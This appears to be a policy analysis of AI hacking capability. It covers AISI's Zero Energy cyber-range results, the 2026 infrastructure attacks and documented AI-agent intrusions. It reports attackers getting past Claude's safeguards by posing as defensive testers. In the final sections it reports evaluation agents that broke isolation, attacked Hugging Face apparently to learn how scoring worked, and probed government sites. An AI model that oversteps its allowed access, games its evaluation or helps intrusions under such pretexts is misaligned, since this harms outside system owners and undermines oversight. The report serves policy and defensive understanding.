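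GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time, and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave the time of the fastest run, and an AFP story carried by The Jakarta Post said the model took "just over five hours".

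The dollar figures cover only the use of the model at OpenAI's public prices, not the testers' time or the work of first getting into a network. A criminal couldn't just buy these runs for $168 each, because the version on sale has safeguards. But judging by these figures, money would not be much of an obstacle for anyone who got hold of an equally good model without safeguards.

The models' methods surprised AISI about as much as their results. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. Here the models had to do something closer to original research than finding a planted flaw, which a model can do by recognising a kind of weakness it may have read about.

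AISI had expected that no publicly available model would complete Zero Energy in 2026. It had been raising its forecasts all year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Professional range builders misjudged this one by a wide margin, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions that models will, or won't, complete the next one.

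AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1. British officials therefore had the result within days of the release at the latest, while network owners outside government waited about two weeks longer for the details.

### How far the result carries over to real networks

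Testing the models with their cyber safeguards off is the right way to measure the danger from a stolen or open-weight model. The danger from a hosted model also depends on its safeguards, which Zero Energy did not test.

Automatic software protected individual machines on the network, but no security team, human or AI, investigated alarms or removed the intruder. A model that spends 15 hours running experiments on a company's servers might well be noticed, and Irregular's evasion scores give little reason to think Astra would hide well.

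How much the lack of defenders in a test range matters depends on how good real defenders are. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes exercises in which CISA's own specialists attacked two infrastructure organisations and gained broad control of the network at both. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other detected nothing. This is a sample of only two, and the attackers were skilled people, not models. But for the organisation that detected nothing, a range without defenders may be fairly realistic.

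A mistake by AISI also made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting point, though without a login, when they should have had to break into outward-facing machines first. In effect, the models started inside the network, so the test gives little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed anyway, so the mistake can't explain the difference between the models.

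AISI's checks missed the router fault on a small network that specialists had spent five months designing to be secure. Real networks are larger and older, so their owners have probably overlooked more faults. AISI plans to correct the fault in the next version and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

Other conditions probably helped the models. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. The missing patches matter less for infrastructure than for a well-run office, because many utilities are more than three months behind. The network was small, had no real users and kept everything on the company's premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security.

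The biggest gap in the case for review is that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The worry is about people with little skill, but here experts set up the model, connected it to the network and gave it a precise goal. The models then worked alone for many hours, so an untrained person with the same setup could presumably have got the same result. Zero Energy does not establish whether that person could have built the setup, chosen a target and gained access to it.

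### A floor, or an easy test?

AISI says its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and the models had no internet access. AISI also thinks the new behaviour it saw suggests the models have abilities beyond those it has published.

This is convincing as a claim about the models, but less so as a claim about attacks on real organisations. Testers can fail to bring out everything a model can do, but a model is unlikely to solve Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 by accident. However, the missing defenders, the router fault and the disabled protections all made success more likely, so models could succeed less often against real organisations than they did in the range.

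Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Help Net Security reported that he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, partly because he expects open-weight models of similar ability during 2027.

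Haigh expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but he warned, according to Diario TI, that detection helps only if they react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was short enough to fit into one night. A bank with a round-the-clock security team has a fair chance of reacting in time, but a town waterworks whose pump operator also looks after the computers may not see the alarm until morning.

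## Did AI play a part in the 2026 attacks on water, power and refrigeration?

In 2026 hackers damaged or stopped equipment at waterworks, food shops and at least one power plant. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model against French supermarkets. No evidence for this had become public by early December, and there seems to be no evidence that AI was used in the attacks on American waterworks or a British power plant. The best-informed claim that AI helped comes from an investigator of an earlier attack in Israel.

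### American water systems

On July 26 and 27, attackers interfered with operational technology (OT) at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until the plant restarted, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept them running by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls but kept the water flowing.

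Braham's officials said the intruders had shut down the controls without damaging the plant or the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'*. The state's technology agency had not yet determined how many of the 30 systems had been disrupted at all, so 30 is the number of affected systems, not the number of outages.

The attacks soon spread. ynetnews' *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026) counted at least seven affected states on August 1. The Telegraph later put the number at 12, including Michigan, Georgia and New Jersey, according to ynetnews. Some places had flooding or low water pressure, and some authorities told people to boil their water.

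No US agency had formally blamed anyone for these attacks by November 10, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026), an NPR report. Unnamed government sources and private analysts have blamed Iran. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, treats the attacks as Iranian and months in the making, based on press reports and analysis by his think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence linking it to the Minnesota hacks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*.

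Seven agencies warned of a similar campaign in April, when they published the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They updated the warning on July 22, four days before the Minnesota attacks. The resemblance makes Iran a reasonable suspect, but officials have not publicly connected the two campaigns, and Minnesota's investigators could not yet tell whether one group carried out all the attacks there.

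Nobody appears to have produced evidence that the attackers used AI in the water attacks. This is only weak evidence that they didn't, because Minnesota is withholding technical details, and a victim's records may show which commands arrived but not whether a person or a model wrote them.

### A small British power plant

Michael Shanks, Britain's energy minister, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. Unnamed sources told The Telegraph that the plant was offline for four days in July and that they suspected Iranian hackers.

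The attack had no noticeable effect on Britain's power supply. Ynetnews reported that a government source called the site "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity and said it was far too small to be legally required to report cyber incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre declined to comment. Neither the government nor The Telegraph's sources are reported to have said how the attackers got in or whether they used AI.

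Britain's Cabinet Office separately estimated a 5 to 25 percent chance that hackers would successfully carry out a serious attack on the country's infrastructure, ynetnews reported. It also warned that AI could speed up such attacks and enable more people to carry them out. This was a general forecast, so it isn't evidence that AI was involved at this plant.

### Refrigerators and hydroelectric plants in France

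Overnight on October 11 and 12, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration equipment at about 700 French retail sites, from supermarkets to butchers. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reported large losses of goods and at least 15 fires, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Some equipment went from −27°C to more than 50°C, according to Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*. The attackers had also disabled the alarms that should have alerted staff, according to a statement by the Paris prosecutor quoted in 世界新聞網's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*.

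ANSSI said the same campaign had hit several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". This may be the most worrying part of the campaign, but the description is vague and could mean anything from a lost display to a stopped turbine.

On November 9 France became the first country to formally blame anyone for the refrigeration attacks. ANSSI named two units of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and said they worked through front groups, including CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Isnaad Front. It cited the hackers' digital infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi, KJZZ reported. The prosecutor added that some internet addresses led back to devices in Iran and announced arrest warrants for three men.

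Hackers can fake traces of a language and route their traffic through another country, so those two clues would be weak by themselves. The link to known infrastructure is probably better evidence, though outsiders can't judge it without the details. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations baseless. It said the French government was "unable even to control refrigerator temperatures" and was trying to blame foreigners for its own failures.

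The French evidence reported so far concerns who carried out the attack. It does not name any AI model or show that the attackers used one.

### Blood banks and the November attacks

On November 1 and 2, hackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at three regional blood banks run by the French Blood Establishment. Staff there monitor the supplies around the clock, so they saved the blood by moving it to other refrigerators, Arab News reported. Most butchers have no overnight staff who could do the same.

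More than 100 shops elsewhere in Europe had similar trouble on November 2. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc* lists nine countries besides France, from Portugal to Finland, and reports later incidents in Germany and Greece. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and it was unclear whether these attacks were connected to the French ones. ANSSI's public evidence mainly concerns October, so the attribution of the November wave is less certain.

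A smaller cyberattack may have hit the United States in August, when food spoiled at grocery stores on several military bases. The Pentagon has not confirmed that it was one. Two unnamed former officials told NPR that some evidence pointed to Iran, though investigators did not have high confidence in that evidence, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026).

### Bessent's claim about a Chinese model

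Bessent made his claim on November 12, in a speech at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He mentioned the refrigerators at "150 grocery stores in France" and then said, "That was a Chinese model." He said Iranians using a Chinese model was probably "the worst of all worlds" and that Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

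He did not name the model, explain what it had done or give any evidence. It might have translated a manual, written code or run the whole attack, and these would have very different implications for policy. His figure of 150 shops was far below the 700 that French officials had announced three days earlier. It resembles the first reports from October, when retailers said 150 to 200 Intermarché supermarkets had been hit.

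A Treasury Secretary may see intelligence that the public does not, so the claim could still be true. But Bessent also had a reason to make it. He was about to travel to China, where he planned to continue talks on AI with the vice-premier, He Lifeng.

Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quoted a Chinese professor who objected that the claim was made without public technical evidence. The newspaper belongs to China's ruling party and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the professor was right that no such evidence had been made public.

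On December 3 it was still unclear how far AI had been involved in the attacks, according to ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, which summarised reporting by Axios and others. Researchers had found possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so these servers presumably sent requests to Claude rather than running it themselves. Nobody had shown that the hackers used Claude in the attacks. But Claude is an American model, so this lead makes Bessent's confidence harder to understand.

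### A food plant in Israel

In May a large food production plant in Israel suffered an attack much like the later ones. Its office printers printed threatening messages, data-wiping malware appeared on its computers, and the compressors in its industrial freezers broke beyond repair. Work stopped for more than a week. Profero, the Israeli company that handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front.

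Omri Segev Moyal, the head of Profero, thinks AI helped. He told NPR that the attackers went "almost like magic" from playing with the system to fully understanding it, then tried a huge number of settings in a short time until the compressor failed. "It wasn't human," he said of the number, according to KJZZ.

Moyal is a much better witness than Bessent because he saw the forensic data. But he inferred the use of AI from the attackers' speed, and an ordinary script can also try settings much faster than a person. A script doesn't explain the attackers' quick understanding as easily. Practice might, because hackers appear to have spoiled the food at a small chain of Israeli grocery stores in March, two months earlier.

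It is also uncertain how much the attackers understood. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) attributes the damage to someone who knew refrigeration engineering. Moyal's description sounds more like trial and error. If that was enough to destroy the compressors, the attackers may not have needed an engineer or a model that could replace one.

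### How a model could help with machinery

An attack that failed gives better evidence of what a model can contribute. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One victim was the water utility in Monterrey. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined the break-in at the utility, and Help Net Security summarised its findings.

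The attacker was looking for data to steal. Claude wrote the 17,000-line program that the attacker used inside the network, and identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to attack the gateway. The attempt failed because the utility's passwords were strong enough, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

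Claude recognised which machine mattered, which usually takes industrial experience, but ordinary password security stopped the attack. This happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so models weaker at hacking than those now prompting government review could already give this kind of help.

An experiment by Claroty, an Israeli industrial-security company, suggests how much time a model could save. According to ynet, the company's researchers used AI and modest computing resources to reproduce in 28 minutes research on industrial refrigeration that had originally taken about six months. But Claroty's staff are specialists and already knew that the problem had a solution. A newcomer would have to ask the right questions without that knowledge, so a trial with people who knew nothing about refrigeration would be more informative. Claroty also sells protection against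 such attacks.

Iranian hackers do seem interested in this kind of help. In October 2024, OpenAI blocked accounts that it linked to Iranian hackers, who had used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment and develop code for attacks. Axios reported in December 2026 that CyberAv3ngers had since gone beyond asking chatbots for help and built models into the infrastructure it uses for attacks. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found signs that the group used LiteLLM, a free program that connects to many models through one interface. Legitimate businesses also use LiteLLM, and finding it does not show which model someone used or for what. But it suggests that the group could switch models if one developer closed its accounts.

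### Old equipment on the open internet

The refrigeration attacks may simply have been easy. According to TechCentral.ie's summary of Reuters reporting, security specialists said many of the affected devices were outdated models or ran old firmware (the built-in software that controls a device). The controllers were connected to the internet so that contractors could monitor temperatures remotely. Vendor contracts often require such connections, and this kind of equipment is slow to patch even when its owner knows about a flaw.

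The Iranian-affiliated hackers described in the US agencies' advisory didn't need an exploit either. They connected to controllers that were reachable from the internet and accepted the connection. WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing threat information, strongly recommends taking such controllers off the open internet in its notice *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026). China's Ministry of State Security drew much the same lesson from the French attacks and advised strong passwords and less exposure.

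CyberAv3ngers also broke into controllers at American water facilities in 2023, when models were far less capable of hacking than they are now. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that the security company Tenable attributes the group's repeated success to small utilities that expose controllers to the internet or run them through consumer remote-access programs.

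The attack on 700 French shops in one night is probably weak evidence that the hackers used AI. A freezer does the same job everywhere, unlike the equipment in a waterworks, so once a small team had learned to spoil the food in one shop, it could probably use a simple program to repeat the attack in hundreds of others.

The timing is also weak evidence of AI involvement, because the war between Iran and the United States began in February 2026, the same year that models became much better at hacking. Alex Orleans of the security company Sublime Security told NPR that the Iranian unit had once again practised on Israeli targets before attacking the same systems in the West. The war and this practice could explain the whole wave of attacks without AI.

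Looking at attackers who have no part in the war is one way to separate the two explanations. If models had already spread the skill to sabotage machinery, more of these attackers should be succeeding. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and found mostly phishing, hidden access and ransomware. It described many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

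ZionSiphon, a piece of malware from the same period, was meant to sabotage Israeli water plants but deleted itself because of a programming error. A good coding model would probably have caught the error, so its developers may not have used one, or may have used it badly. In either case, the wide availability of coding models had not made the developers competent. The review ended in June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show what attackers have been able to do since.

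Weak equipment does not rule out AI. It explains how the hackers got in, while Moyal's suspicion is about how quickly they learned to do damage once inside. Both explanations could be true of the Israeli plant. Exposed devices and earlier practice seem enough to explain the attacks on the French shops. AI may also have helped there, but nobody has shown that it did.

### What the attacks add to the case for review

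The attacks are good evidence that infrastructure is fragile and that a hostile state is willing to damage it. If France is right, Iran attacked civilian businesses in a country that was not a main party to the war, and may have endangered that country's blood supply. Operators have reason to disconnect exposed controllers and practise manual control whether or not the hackers used a model. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in November that Iranian attacks had historically been localised and caused minimal damage to poorly protected sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). That description fits most of the 2026 attacks, though attacks on 700 sites in one night are hard to call localised.

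These attacks offer less support for reviewing models. If the hackers used no AI, pre-release review would not have prevented the attacks. If they used a downloadable Chinese model, as Bessent's remark might imply, American testers would have had no say in its release. The testers could have studied the model afterwards and warned operators, but operators already had a warning about exposed controllers.

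Review would have been most likely to help if the hackers had used an American hosted model. Before release, testers could check whether the model would help a suspicious user sabotage a refrigeration system, and the developer could then train it to refuse such requests or monitor for them. But testers would have to include this in their tests, and Executive Order 14409 selects models for their hacking ability, whereas the help Claude gave in Monterrey depended partly on knowledge of what industrial equipment is for.

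The case for review therefore depends more on future attacks than on these. Iran has shown that it is willing to attack infrastructure, and thousands of exposed devices give it the opportunity. Claroty's experiment and the UK AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated industrial network both suggest that models could supply more of the skill it lacks. If they do, hackers will probably start to damage plants that differ from one another, or that are well protected, without months of preparation. Such attacks would be much stronger evidence of AI involvement than the warming of 700 refrigerators. A developer's records showing that the attackers had used its model to plan them would be stronger still.

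## What do documented intrusions by AI agents show?

There are good records of hackers using AI for espionage and data theft, but not for sabotage. In 2025 Anthropic described a campaign it had found in its own logs. Since August 2026, criminals and state-linked groups have used ARTEX, an openly published framework, to attack organisations around the world with AI models.

AI agents have also got into real systems without an attacker directing them, while their developers were testing or training them. Those cases come later in this section because a hostile user and a badly contained test call for different remedies.

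### The campaign Anthropic found in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It closed the group's accounts, told the victims and alerted the authorities.

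People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

Other specialists doubted that this was as new as Anthropic claimed. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some thought the company had played down the role of humans, and that some suspected the claims were marketing. The 80 to 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Routine scanning makes up much of the work in an intrusion, so the remaining 10 to 20 percent may have included most of the difficult decisions. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because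 only Anthropic has the logs. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists the campaign but describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

However, the report includes unflattering details that marketing material would probably have left out. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as logins that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It seems reasonable to accept that Claude did most of the work but to doubt that it could have run the campaign without the operators.

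If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no developer would have had logs to examine.

### A framework that works with any model

In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX is meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, which is software that gives an AI model tools, a shared record of what it has discovered, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. ARTEX contains no model itself, so the user connects it to one of their choice, which could be Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or a Chinese model such as DeepSeek.

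The FBI said in an alert on November 13 that malicious actors had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, health care, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Privileged access means control of an administrator's account or something close to it, which usually lets an intruder read data and change settings across a network.

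Attackers targeted the listed sectors, but many of the attacks failed. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) pointed out that the alert does not name any hospital or government department that attackers are confirmed to have breached with ARTEX.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on October 8 after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO is also circulating. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and there are presumably many more panels that researchers cannot see.

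The FBI also found that the attackers had most often connected Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's cheaper Flash family. The alert, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), attributes this to the models' abilities, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

Cost matters because agents process a lot of text. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At that volume, each dollar in the price per million tokens adds about $1,400 to the bill. An attacker with 200 targets therefore has a strong reason to prefer a cheap model that is good enough over the best one available.

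### ConnectWise and its customers

The FBI's most widely quoted figure comes from an attack on ConnectWise, which sells software to companies that manage other organisations' computers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group gained control of the identities that some of ConnectWise's cloud applications used to log in to customers' systems, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate Microsoft 365 environments).

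Microsoft was counting attempts to access these tenants, although Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise had "enabled access" to them. The number of successes is smaller and less certain. Huntress, a security company, had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by October 16. A day later it had found activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successful sign-ins, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

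The same group also made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess passwords at eight organisations. Speed was little use against accounts that locked after repeated wrong guesses. The group had much more success with stolen application identities, but it is not clear how it got them or whether AI helped. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like an ordinary script working from a list.

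Microsoft's finding that the group used ARTEX is well supported, but it is hard to establish how much the framework contributed to the damage. After the attack, ConnectWise took several cloud services offline, including its backup service, and expected restoration to take days.

### Two hundred targets in eleven days

The best documented hostile campaign is the work of Vapor Panda, an espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the AI agents at work, including instructions a human operator had typed in Chinese. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, starting on October 17. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecommunications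 providers.

CrowdStrike has given two figures for how many of these attacks succeeded. Its report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a back door. But the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. Nine is the safer figure for arguments that depend on proof, though the true total is probably higher.

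Some of the victims run critical infrastructure. The group compromised telecommunications providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, and its American targets included organisations in the nuclear sector. CrowdStrike's findings concern espionage, however, not interference with operational technology (OT).

ARTEX increased the group's speed. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of an agent's commands may be wasted, however. As far as CrowdStrike knows, the group had never used AI in its intrusions before. It also began attacking several industries that it had not attacked before.

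The human operator still supplied some of the most useful material. In an intrusion at a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file containing keys that the victim had probably never replaced. The agent used them to read officials' email and then, with another leaked key, to enter the internal network. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* identifies the victim as the foreign ministry, though this is the newspaper's inference. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has confirmed that a known Chinese group attacked the ministry, but CrowdStrike has not named the Greek victim.

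### How much skill the attackers needed

The FBI said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. If that is true, ARTEX supports the first premise of the case for review. Vapor Panda is poor evidence for this premise, because Meyers said the group was already sophisticated before it used AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports his view that AI made existing kinds of attack faster and larger but did not create a new kind.

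Two South Korean cases may be better evidence. In one, an attacker stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike thinks this was probably one person based in China, with no confirmed link to the state. In the other, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out using ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Both cases suggest that very small teams can now attack on a scale that used to take many people. They don't establish how much the attackers already knew about hacking, though a court might find out by asking what the suspects had managed before July 2026.

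Kaspersky investigated another campaign, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day exploring the network and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an AI agent, they took three to four days to gain control of the network's main administrator accounts. The case suggests that an agent replaces human work in the slow middle stage of an attack, which used to limit how many victims a team could handle.

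Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, without human involvement, iTnews reported. He called the ARTEX campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers. Recorded Future (2026) similarly found that most of the AI-assisted activity it saw in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods. ARTEX appeared just after that period, so this finding may already be a little out of date.

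### The attack on the European Commission

On October 22 the European Commission detected an attack on its systems. It said nothing publicly until Politico reported the incident on November 19. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, then confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that had misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026).

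Regnier did not name the tool or the attackers, and he did not answer when reporters asked whether the tool was Chinese. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, an unnamed EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions from cyber attacks, had identified the tool as ARTEX. The claim is plausible, because CERT-EU warned about ARTEX in early November and said it had seen similar activity against the bodies it protects. But the Commission has confirmed only that AI was used, not that the tool was ARTEX.

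The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission caused at least some of this disruption by taking applications offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a smaller one. A Commission spokesperson said it had notified affected individuals (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

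The October cyberattack was the first involving an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). The Commission had disclosed two other cyber incidents earlier in 2026, but no one reported AI as the cause of either.

### Would a review of the top models have caught this?

Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model that is unlikely to go through review under Executive Order 14409. This may suggest that pre-release review is aimed at the wrong models.

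This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. If that was an American frontier model, the group may have saved it for the hardest steps, and it would then have mattered much more than its share of the tokens suggests. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek covers only the ARTEX installations that analysts managed to examine, and attackers who hide their installations better may also choose different models.

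American models have played a part. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to CrowdStrike, the suspect in the attacks on South Korean financial institutions had allegedly combined ARTEX with Claude Code. The 2025 campaign relied on Claude throughout.

But a review probably would not have stopped the 2025 campaign either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the same month, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes in AISI's tests. It would probably have fallen below a threshold designed to pick out models such as Mythos Preview. The attackers made up for their model's weaknesses by running many copies and checking the results. A review limited to the most capable models will miss weaker ones that can be used in attacks that depend on persistence and low cost.

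The usual process of testing a model before release and repairing the software flaws found would not have helped much in these cases either, because the attackers of ConnectWise and the Greek government body relied on stolen or leaked credentials. The victims would not have learned from a list of software flaws that they needed to replace those credentials.

Review could still have some effect on hosted models if it tested their safeguards as well as their capabilities. In 2025 the attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were doing defensive testing. The FBI found that DeepSeek's models offered little resistance to the same pretence. Testers could check before release whether this pretence gets a new model to help with an attack, and developers could verify who their users are.

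A developer that vets its customers carefully may still end up serving someone who has stolen a customer's access key. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents searching for keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used the stolen keys to run further searches. Amazon had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved and could not verify everything the agents reported doing.

So the conclusion holds for the attacks seen so far, with an exception for some American hosted models. It is a weaker guide to future attacks, because ARTEX accepts whatever model its user connects, and an attacker who obtains a much stronger model can use it the same day. Officials would at least know what that model can do if its developer had submitted it for review, but they might not if it is an open-weight model from elsewhere.

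### Developers' own agents

Hugging Face hosts models and data for AI developers around the world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the evaluation. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

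Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI says it did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after that disclosure. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

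Other incidents involved government systems. A developer's agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer. Probing a site for ways in is less serious than getting in, but the site's owner cannot tell a confused agent from a hostile one and has to respond as if to an attack.

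AISI has tried to measure how often agents do such things. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with access to the live internet. These actions occurred in at most 19 runs, or fewer than one in six, and they were not necessarily attacks. The result still partly answers the objection that a model attacking a supplier in AISI's simulated tests might be responding to signs that the network is fake. On the live internet, the agents could affect real people's systems.

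These incidents are better evidence than ARTEX that an AI system can attack without a person choosing the target, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks on power or water, because the agents were working on other tasks and got into whatever systems were in their way. An agent with access to a utility's network could do damage in the same way, but none of these incidents involved such an agent.

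### Dangers that come before release

The Hugging Face attack happened during a developer's internal evaluation and endangered outsiders who had no connection to the model. A check just before release would have come too late to protect them.

This argument is strong for harm during testing and training, but a check at release is still useful. A developer that finds its agents attacking outsiders before release can expect some customers' agents to do the same afterward, when far more copies will be running and fewer experts will be watching. Reviewers who have the records of such an incident can ask whether the developer has fixed the cause. Without those records, they could easily miss the problem, because an agent may behave well for weeks in a small number of official tests.

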